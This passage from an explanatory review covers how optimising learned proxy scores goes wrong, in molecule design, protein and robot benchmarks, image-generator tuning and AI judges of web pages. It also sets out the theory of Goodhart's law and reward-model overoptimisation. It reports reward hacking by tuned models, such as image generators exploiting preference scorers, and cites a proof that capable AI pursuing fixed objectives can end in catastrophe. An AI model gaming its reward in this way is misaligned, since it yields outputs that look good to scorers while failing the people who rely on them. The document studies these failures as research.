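More serious scores than penalised logP have similar weaknesses. Docking software, for example, simulates how well a molecule fits into a pocket on a protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) reports that a program optimising only the docking score returned greasy, carbon-rich molecules, which tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve badly. It states that "these are not meaningful molecules" and notes that the best molecules from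 three other programs had drug-likeness scores of only about 0.22 to 0.32.

*Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) reports that molecules predicted to be active often prove inactive when chemists make and test them, according to a summary published by the drug-design company Iktos. The main reason given is over-optimisation of the predicted scores, during which the real scores stay flat or fall.

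### Checking one scorer against another

Before making a molecule, a team can check whether a different scorer also rates it highly. Renz and colleagues used this check in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019) to look for failures that the usual performance measures miss. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto describe and repeat the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022).

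Renz and colleagues used molecules that chemists had tested against one of three proteins. For each protein, they split the molecules into two halves and trained a scorer on the first half to guide the optimiser. They trained one control scorer on the same half, using different random numbers, and another on the second half. All three scorers were random forests, collections of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. The score was the share of trees that classified the molecule as active.

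During optimisation, the guiding score rose while the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimiser was exploiting quirks of the guiding scorer. They suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising, although this means withholding a good part of the data from that scorer.

Langevin and colleagues found that the optimiser need not be the cause of the disagreement between scorers, because the three scorers already disagreed about ordinary molecules. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training any scorer, added close chemical variants of them, and compared the three scorers' ratings of this sample. For EGFR, one of the three proteins, the molecules with the highest guiding scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored less than 0.2 on the scorer trained on the other half of the data. The datasets contained only 667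 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. With so little data, a molecule that comes top on one scorer will usually score worse on another, even if no optimiser was involved.

Langevin and colleagues then set up two tasks in which the scorers agreed on ordinary molecules, and the large gap no longer appeared during optimisation. However, they also started the search from molecules in the same dataset, whereas the original study had started from a random sample of a general database. This kept the search closer to molecules the scorers could judge, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better scorers from that of a better starting point. They think both are necessary, and acknowledge that the optimisers in the original study may still have exploited quirks to some extent.

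Even when all the scorers agreed, some of the molecules were useless. One program produced repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms. The scorers worked from a list of the small fragments in each molecule, so a bizarre molecule could have much the same description as a sensible one. A second scorer that uses the same descriptions won't reveal this fault.

### Keeping the search near the data

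If a scorer is reliable only near its training data, one remedy is to keep the optimiser there. Brookes and colleagues did this by looking for designs that are likely to meet the target and also plausible as members of the original collection:

p(x | target) ∝ P(target | x) × p(x)

The scorer supplies P(target | x), the chance that design x meets the target. The other factor, p(x), comes from a generative model, which learns what the original designs look like and can produce more like them. Suppose the scorer gives protein A a 90% chance of being bright enough and protein B a 30% chance, but A is a million times less probable under the generative model. The product of the two factors is then much higher for B.

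Designs that meet an ambitious target are so rare that sampling from p(x) might never produce one. Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS) therefore raises the target in stages. At each stage it draws designs from its current search model and fits the next model to the most promising ones, giving less weight to designs that are improbable under the original p(x).

Brookes and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins, which biologists use as glowing labels. They trained scorers on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of a real dataset and used several programs to design brighter ones. They estimated the "true" brightness of the new proteins with another statistical model, fitted to the full dataset, and did not make the proteins themselves. Programs that ignored p(x) produced sequences with high predicted brightness and low true brightness, while CbAS achieved the highest true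 brightness. Avoiding misleadingly high scores might be harder in a laboratory than it was in this simulation.

Trabucco and colleagues took a different approach and changed how the scorer learns. In their method, conservative objective models or COMs, the scorer f is a neural network trained to minimise

½ × average over the data of (f(x) − y)² + α × (average of f over optimised designs − average of f over the data)

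where y is the measured quality of design x. The first part is ordinary training, which penalises the squared error on measured designs. To calculate the second part, the program takes designs from the dataset and improves each of them with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current version of the scorer. These are the designs an optimiser would be likely to return, and training pushes their scores down.

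Suppose the scorer gives the measured designs an average of 6, and 50 steps of gradient ascent produce designs that it scores at 9. The penalty is then α(9 − 6), or 3α. Training can shrink the penalty by lowering the scores of the optimised designs, while the squared-error term keeps the scores of the measured designs close to their measurements. After each adjustment, the program runs gradient ascent again to find designs that now score too high, and lowers their scores too.

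The penalty can't distinguish a false 9 from a true one, so an excellent design outside the data also loses points. If α is too large, the optimiser never leaves the dataset, and if it is too small, the mistakes return. Trabucco and colleagues had the program adjust α so that the gap between the two averages stayed below a fixed limit, 0.5 for designs with continuous features. They also proved that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the scores of the optimised designs are on average no higher than their true values. Individual designs can still be overrated, and the proof covers only as many steps of gradient ascent as the program used in training.

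On seven test problems, COMs averaged 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent on an ordinary scorer and 0.852 for the next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several scorers. COMs were best, or within the margin of error of the best, on four of the seven. Most of the lead came from the simulated robots. In setting the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot, COMs did about 1.3 times as well as the best earlier method. Plain gradient ascent did slightly better than COMs at designing short DNA sequences.

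### Where these methods stand in 2026

The seven problems come from *Design-Bench* (2022), a benchmark in which each program gets a fixed set of measured designs and cannot test new ones while searching. The paper notes that even plain gradient ascent did well. In September 2026, Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five problems from the benchmark, four of which Trabucco and colleagues had also used. Their own method, UGTL, came first. It builds paths through the dataset from poor designs to good ones and trains a generative model to continue them.

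| Problem | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | CbAS | COMs | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.846 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Body of a four-legged robot | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.896 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.421 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

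On the two robot problems, plain gradient ascent produced a worse robot than the best one a team already had. On the other three problems, it beat both CbAS and COMs. Its average rank over all five was 12.0 out of 25, against 10.3 for COMs and 16.7 for CbAS. By 2026, the two pioneering methods, CbAS and COMs, were no longer near the top, and their caution made their results slightly worse wherever the ordinary scorer was good enough.

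In the DNA problem, each design is a sequence of 8 letters. DNA has four letters, so there are only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, and the dataset contains 32,898 of them. An optimiser can't get far from the data when they cover about half of all possible designs. In the ant-like robot problem, each design has 60 continuous measurements and the dataset has only about 10,000 examples, which leaves a vast space of designs that nobody has tested.

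These scores overstate how well a single design would do. Each program submits 128 designs, and the benchmark evaluates all of them but counts only the best, so a program could win even if the other 127 were useless. For some of the seven original problems, including superconductors and fluorescent proteins, the "true" value also comes from a trained model, which may have its own errors that a program can exploit.

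Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that researchers have been training scorers to predict accurate values when an optimiser only needs the designs in the right order. A scorer that overrates every design by 10 points has a large average error but still identifies the best one. They trained a scorer on pairs of designs, one good and one mediocre, and penalised it when it failed to score the good one clearly higher. On a standard test function with three peaks, with only the worst 60% of designs in the training data, this scorer recovered all three peaks, while ordinary training blurred them.

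Even so, the scorers misranked more designs as distance from the data grew. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no method can avoid over-optimism when the best designs are too far from anything measured. Their theorem doesn't quite establish this, because it only sets an upper limit on the error, and the error can be low even when that limit is high. Balkanski and Singer's proofs are better evidence that some problems can't be solved from a fixed dataset.

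Kim and colleagues explain that a team that can't test its designs should avoid regions where the scorer is uncertain, but a team that can make even a few new measurements should test some designs from those regions, because each result corrects the scorer where it is least certain.

### Image generators and preference scores

Tuning usually adjusts the whole image generator so that its pictures score better in general, rather than improving one picture at a time. Any flaw this introduces affects all the pictures the generator makes afterwards. The scorers are networks trained on people's ratings or choices, or on whether a picture matches its prompt.

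DRaFT, a method from 2023, tunes a generator directly with the scorer's gradients. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), DRaFT's developers reported that tuned generators sometimes lost diversity and produced visual patterns specific to the scorer. Another group suspected that such methods are especially prone to over-optimisation because they use the gradients directly, and suggested reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores.

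Hong and colleagues found considerable over-optimisation when they used reinforcement learning to tune an image generator, Janus-Pro, for up to about 3,000 steps. They used several scorers, including HPS, which predicts human preference; GDino, which detects whether the objects named in the prompt are present; and ORM, a language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt. With HPS, the pictures became vivid and over-saturated, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. GDino and ORM led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier results but didn't eliminate the over-saturation.

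With every scorer, the generator also produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, where one picture in each pair had visible faults, and checked which one each scorer scored higher.

| Scorer | Prefers the sound picture | Tie | Prefers the faulty picture |
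|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward (new) | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did barely better than chance, and Aesthetic Score did worse. GDino and ORM mostly gave both pictures the same score, which is understandable because a racket with a bent frame is still recognisable as a racket. An ordinary search can produce such defects. If a scorer doesn't penalise extra limbs, tuning does not discourage them, and may add more if they come with something the scorer rewards.

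The last row shows the researchers' remedy, a vision-language model whose instructions were tuned on about 200 example pictures to recognise such faults. On the WISE benchmark, adding it to HPS raised the generator's realism score from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547. The untuned generator scored only 0.355 for realism, so tuning on HPS alone had also made the pictures more realistic by this measure, despite the garish colours. The new scorer is itself a learned proxy and got 39 of the 202 pairs wrong, so longer tuning might well exploit its weaknesses too.

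The way a training method uses a score can make over-optimisation worse. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes tuning a generator with a version of HPS. The score kept rising while the pictures became severely over-saturated at around step 160. The paper attributes part of the problem to GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO generates a group of pictures for one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A group with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 therefore produces the same training signal as one with 0.331, 0.332, 0.333 and 0.334. The differences in the second group may be meaningless, but the generator learns from them just as strongly. The paper instead compares the pictures in pairs and rewards each one according to the share of comparisons it wins, which kept the pictures from degrading during long training.

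Image researchers also have their own way of staying near the data. They subtract a penalty from the score:

score − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned generator's output distribution has moved from the original generator's. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a version of this penalty reduced the generator's tendency to produce blank white backgrounds while scores stayed high.

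The paper also lists results for an earlier method with and without the penalty. The untuned generator averaged 22.34 on PickScore, a scorer trained on people's choices between pictures. Tuning raised this to 23.41 without the penalty and 23.31 with it, so the penalty reduced the gain by only about a tenth. These figures don't measure how much better the pictures looked to people, because PickScore and the table's other measures are all automatic scorers.

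### AI judges of web pages

Language models now write whole web pages, and other models grade those pages from screenshots, video or code. A team could use such a judge as the objective function for a model that writes pages, so it matters how closely its judgments match people's.

In *WebMMU* (2025), models turned sketches of web pages into code and an AI judge graded the results. People checked 100 of the grades, and the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. The benchmark's judge agreed with people in 89% of cases when marking answers to questions about websites, and experts endorsed 91% of its assessments of edits to a page's code. Percentages and correlations aren't directly comparable, but the judge seems to have been much better at deciding whether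 an answer was right than whether a page was well laid out.

Detailed instructions help AI judges agree with human experts. *WebVR* (2026) tests whether models can recreate a web page from a video of it, and gives the judge a rubric listing specific things to check on each page. Without the rubric, AI judges agreed with interface experts 59.3% to 66.7% of the time, depending on whether they saw code, video or both. With it, they agreed 76.7% to 86.7% of the time. The judges without a rubric also gave inflated scores that differed little between models of different quality. Based on experience with GRPO, such scores would be a poor basis for training, because training would magnify differences that mean very little.

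A rubric is little use for judging qualities it doesn't list. It works best when there is a right answer to check against, such as when a model has to copy an existing page. For a new page, somebody would first have to write down what makes it good, which is the same difficulty designers had with objective functions.

Judges can also approve too many bad proposals. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge proposed improvements to interfaces, and the model approved 43% of the proposals it should have rejected. If 20 of 100 proposals were good, a judge with that error rate would approve about 34 of the 80 bad ones, so most of the approved changes would be bad even if it approved every good one. A program that generated more proposals and kept all those the judge approved would accumulate more of these mistakes.

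Adding one sentence that told the judge to be conservative improved its agreement with the majority of human reviewers from 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0.48 means that the judge and reviewers agree on 74% of proposals, if each approves half of them and chance agreement is therefore 50%. On the same assumption, a newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 80% agreement (kappa 0.591), and human experts averaged 86% with one another (0.724). The paper treats the human figure as the ceiling, which is reasonable for estimating how well a judge could do. But experts probably disagree for varied reasons, whereas a single judge may make the same mistake on thousands of pages, and an optimiser can learn to rely on that mistake.

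These three studies measured agreement and did not train a page-writing model against the judge, so they can't show what such training would do to the pages. In the image work, Hong and colleagues chose HPS partly because it correlates strongly with human preferences, yet tuning on it still produced garish pictures. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary pages may likewise be a poor guide to its agreement on pages a model has learned to write for it. A simple experiment would be to train a model against one judge, track its score from a judge built by another company, and show people pages from several stages of the training.

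## When pushing a proxy further does harm: the theory

Some of the best-scoring designs in earlier experiments were plainly bad, like the maths game's enormous submarine, while others were good, but not quite as good as their scores. The difference affects how long to run an optimiser. There is no reason to stop while the design is still improving, even if it improves by less than its score, but once it has started to get worse, an earlier version was better. Several mathematical models describe when each happens, and the answer depends largely on how the scorer's errors behave at the extremes.

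### The best of 1,000 designs

Suppose each design's score is its true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A program scores 1,000 designs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Each score adds a true value and an error, drawn independently from standard bell curves, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. True value and error vary equally, so on average the winner's true value is half its score, or about 2.3.

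| Designs compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if the scorer made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The winning design's score is twice its true value, but a design worth 2.3 is still better than about 99 in 100. Comparing more designs makes the overestimate bigger and also makes the winner better.

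Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula. For a normal error that averages zero, it is

expected true value = average + (score − average) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the fraction would be 1/10. The best of 1,000 designs would then score about 10 and be worth about 1.

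In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of disappointment the optimiser's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. They proposed shrinking each estimate towards the average before choosing, as the formula does.

If every design's score has the same error variance, shrinking corrects the winner's score but doesn't change which design wins. It can change the winner when some designs have had more testing than others. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and layout A scores 3 in a small test with an error variance of 4. Its expected true value is 3 × 1/5, or 0.6. Layout B scores only 2, but in a large test with an error variance of 0.25. Its expected true value is 2 × 1/1.25, or 1.6, so the team should choose B.

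### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect in these examples regressional Goodhart, and they think it "cannot be avoided". Anyone who selects designs by an inexact measure also selects for the measure's errors.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation takes designs into a range where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The scorer may be a simplification that is accurate enough only for ordinary designs, like the formula that predicted a quick tap on a 2 mm Cancel button. A different kind of failure can also become important at the extreme. For example, crushing strength no longer indicates whether a column is safe once an optimiser has made it thin enough to buckle.

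In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the measure without having the expected effect on the goal. Suppose an online shop notices that visitors who spend longer on a product page buy more, because interested people read the details. A designer then spreads the details over five tabs. Visitors spend longer on the page, but they are no more interested. Time on the page would still have been useful for choosing which visitors to send a catalogue to, because choosing them this way would not have changed why people stayed.

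Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or programs with goals of their own. For example, a marketplace might use a bandit algorithm to show whichever photo of a product gets the most clicks. Sellers who know this could upload misleading photos. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

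Only the adversarial variant requires an adversary. A formula and a search procedure are enough to produce regressional and extremal failures, and in the causal example the designer may be trying to help.

The variants also differ in how much harm they can do. Gao and colleagues point out that if regressional Goodhart were the only problem, and their formula's assumptions held, the true value would rise whenever the score did. If the true value falls as the score rises, either the errors don't fit those assumptions or another variant is involved.

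### When a few errors are enormous

A bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare, and the calculation for 1,000 designs relies on this. Suppose instead that a bug in the scorer adds anything from a hundred points to many millions to the score of one design in 1,000. The affected designs are no better or worse than the others. If the program comes across any of them, it picks the one with the largest bonus, and the true value of that design is 0 on average.

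| Designs compared | Chance that the bug affects none of them | Winner's true value without the bug | Winner's true value with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The best policy would be to stop after comparing a little over a hundred designs. A team that compared 10,000 could expect to do no better than if it had picked one at random.

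*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Incomes and financial returns are common examples. If the errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to the true value, and very good designs are sufficiently rarer than very large errors, then stricter selection eventually brings the true value back to that of an unselected design. If the errors have thin enough tails, like those of a bell curve, and there is no limit to how good a design can be, the true value keeps rising. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the heavy-tailed result, where the search effort is wasted but the outcome is no worse than choosing at random.

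Kwa and colleagues also show that the usual penalty, which is based on KL divergence from the original generator, may not help. Suppose one output in a billion is scored a million points too high. A generator that learned to produce such outputs once in every 10,000 attempts would raise its average score by 100, but its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.001, so the penalty would barely affect it. By comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives a divergence of about 5.9.

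To see whether real scorers have such errors, the researchers examined two reward models, which are scorers trained to predict which of two language model answers people will prefer. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and most of the results were consistent with thin tails. A random sample of 16,000 would probably miss an error that affects one text in a million, so they also searched deliberately for high-scoring text. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. A more powerful search might have found something worse.

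A high correlation between score and true value doesn't rule out heavy-tailed errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) estimate how selective one can safely be if the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, and the true value has an upper limit. With a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least roughly the top half of designs. With 0.99, one should keep at least the top 14%, and safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

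These limits are rough, and they would be far too cautious for other kinds of error. If true value and error both followed bell curves, then with a correlation of 0.99 the score would stay informative down to about the top two designs in 100 billion. So two scorers can agree equally well with people on ordinary designs but differ enormously in how much optimisation makes them uninformative.

The effect of optimisation also depends on the tail of the true values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a case in which optimisation remains useful because exceptional quality is more common than equally large errors. A very high score is then more likely to reflect real quality than error. For example, Bing's new advert layout made so much money that it set off an alarm, and the gain was real.

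### When bad designs get the largest errors

Optimisation can leave a team worse off than choosing at random if the errors favour bad designs. In the example with the bug, if the affected designs had an average true value of −1 instead of 0, the highest-scoring of 10,000 designs would be worth about −1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case in which worse designs have heavier-tailed errors, so the true value of the selected design falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so checking the mean and variance wouldn't reveal the problem.

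A link between error and quality doesn't necessarily do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when true value and error are jointly normal but related. For very strict selection, the true value is about

score × (V + C) / (V + E + 2C)

where V and E are the two variances, as before, and C is the covariance between true value and error, which is positive if better designs tend to get larger errors. If the true value varies more than the error, this fraction is always positive, so pushing the score higher still helps.

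The fraction can become negative if the error varies more than the true value. With V = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point. But V + C is also the covariance between score and true value, so such a scorer would already tend to give worse designs higher scores in an ordinary sample. A team could discover this by checking a modest number of designs before optimising. With other distributions, an ordinary sample may not reveal the problem.

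Kwa and colleagues give an example with no heavy tails. The true value follows a standard bell curve. The scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad designs, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary designs, meaning those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero for every kind of design. Even so, nearly all the highest scores go to ordinary designs that got lucky, and stricter selection can't raise the average true value without limit. (The paper gives the limiting value as 0. It should be 1, because the better designs within the ordinary range need less luck to reach a high score.)

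El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how a plausible mistake could produce errors of this kind. They simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the program has already shown. In the test used to choose the program's main setting, users were ten times harder to sway than they really were. Across 100,000 settings, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting with the best test score, 0.19, scored 61,099 on the test but only 986 for true satisfaction. A setting of 0.31 would have scored 56,539 for true satisfaction. The researchers don't treat this simple simulation as strong evidence about real recommendation systems.

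### Objectives that leave something out

A score can have no error and still lead to bad designs because it omits something people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case. One of its examples is a content feed with four desirable attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The feed's total value is the sum of the four. Because people's attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100.

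The feed's designers optimise only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure than diversity and wellbeing. Suppose revenue and quality both start at 1, and diversity and wellbeing both start at 7. To raise the first two together, the program lowers the other two by equal amounts.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
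| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the proxy score from 2 to 10 adds four points of total value, but raising it further to 14.1 takes away almost six, leaving the feed worse than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final design, every attribute omitted from the score will be at its minimum. If one were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it and use the freed resources to improve the score, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

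They also prove that the total value can end up below any level you care to name, but this requires several assumptions:

- People always prefer more of every attribute, and every attribute uses up some of a shared, limited resource.
- The score covers only some of the attributes, and the optimiser pushes it as high as it can go.
- Any sufficiently large change, in whatever direction, leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to ensure this.
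- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

Under these conditions, it makes no difference which attributes the score includes or what kind of optimiser the designers use.

Screen space is an example of a limited resource. Suppose a layout program is rewarded for making the most popular buttons large, and the score ignores the help link, the undo button and the blank space that makes a page easy to read. If the screen has unused room, the popular buttons can grow without taking space from anything else. Once the screen is full, they can grow only by shrinking the elements the score ignores, until those reach their minimum sizes. The minimum sizes then determine much of the layout, as they did for the Cancel button that came out at exactly 10 mm.

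The theorem's unlimited losses don't carry over to a screen, because a button's size can't fall below zero, but a missing undo button could still be a serious fault. Other things people want, such as clear labels and good contrast, take up little or no extra space, so sacrificing them would raise the score less. They could still be poor, because improving them wouldn't raise the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding everything the score omits at its current level. In the layout example, the program could move the help link but not shrink it. This prevents the loss, though someone still has to know what to protect.

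Another option is to change the score as the design changes, so that it always counts the attributes for which a little more of the shared resource would do the most good. In the content feed, those are always the attributes with the lowest values, so the score should count revenue and quality at first. When all four attributes reach 5, the designers should stop optimising. This works only if they check often enough to keep up with the optimiser, and if the optimiser never reduces an omitted attribute without gaining something the score counts. Without the second condition, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the optimiser off at once.

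### How hard it is to build a model of net harm

The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* looks for a simple model in which optimising something close to the goal is worse than not optimising at all, and calls finding one "surprisingly non-trivial". If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the best strategy is to optimise the proxy as hard as possible. The essay concludes that "absent some much more substantive assumptions, there is no Goodhart effect."

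The essay uses the Soviet nail factory to explain what else is needed. The same proxy can be safe there for one decision and harmful for another. The number of nails is a good measure for deciding how many machines to run, because another machine makes more nails of the same size, but a bad one for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller.

Whether pushing a proxy does harm also depends on the starting point. If the moulds are so big that the nails are useless, shrinking the moulds improves both the number of nails and their size. A well-run factory will already have made the changes that improve everything at once. Economists call its position Pareto optimal, which means no measure can improve unless another gets worse. From there, making more nails has to worsen their size or strength. Even that might be worthwhile at first if the factory was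 making too few nails.

This suggests that optimising a neglected design is safer than optimising one that experts have refined for years. The phone-layout experiment weakly supports this. The recipe planner that started out bad improved more than the one that started out good, though the difference could be luck.

The most alarming recent result also depends on strong assumptions. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will do worse than one acting at random, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The objective has to cover many alternatives because any one safe outcome, however well described, may be unattainable. If any particular outcome is attainable in only one situation in a million, the objective needs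 about a million times as much information.

The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about the others, or at least about those outside a group of similar outcomes. It also assumes that optimising an arbitrary objective usually ends badly, and that the system knows exactly how to get whatever scores best. A layout program is very different because it can only rearrange known elements, and similar layouts are usually about equally good. Marklund and colleagues describe most known examples of reward hacking as benign, and note that people can typically fix the objective once they see the problem.

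*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes the result worse. It recommends checking a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face in use.

### The peak in reward-model experiments

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a check in detail. Measuring true quality at many levels of optimisation would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to predict which answer the gold model would rate higher. Finally, they optimised answers against a smaller model and used the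 gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score, as in the example with 1,000 designs. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. The researchers measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

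ln n − (n − 1)/n

so d is about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Generating sixty times as many answers increases this measure of pressure by only about 30%.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept going up. The gold scores fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

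The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all its improvement at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its improvement at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

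Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model wrote better answers before optimisation but didn't over-optimise any more than a smaller one.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional Goodhart and the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart. As an example of extremal Goodhart, longer answers may be better within the range of the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length and continues to do so after extra length stops helping. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

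The theory of heavy tails doesn't easily explain the fall in the gold score, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have thin tails. If errors were thin-tailed and unrelated to quality, the gold score should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, because answers that exploit the small model's mistakes also tend to have features people dislike. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

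*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar peaked curve for methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They proposed that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

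√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. More optimisation helps until K reaches about ln M, and after that only more data can help. The logarithm makes progress slow. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

For the smallest reward model, a straight-line fit against √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak improvement, compared with 80.3% for √M. But a fit against ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns diminish sharply but does not establish the exact formula.

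In the proof behind the formula, the gold score levels off rather than falling. The proof assumes an ideal scorer that rates each answer at its expected true value given the data, much like the shrunken estimates that correct the optimiser's curse. Picking the answer that such a scorer rates highest can't do harm on average, however many answers there are. Real reward models don't shrink their scores correctly for unusual answers, which may be why the gold score can fall.

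All these experiments used an AI model, the gold model, in place of people. The curves show what happens when one learned scorer is used as a proxy for another, so they leave out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

### Deciding when to stop

Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxy exists that does better than no optimisation, no matter how little information the designer can supply about the goal, provided that the optimiser doesn't push it too hard. They call this result Goldilocks' law. It doesn't show how to find that proxy or how hard to push it.

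The two usual ways to limit optimisation pressure are to penalise distance from the starting point and to stop early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two had much the same effect. The penalty made training settle sooner but did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The researchers warn that this might depend on their training settings. Conservative scorers are another way to limit the damage.

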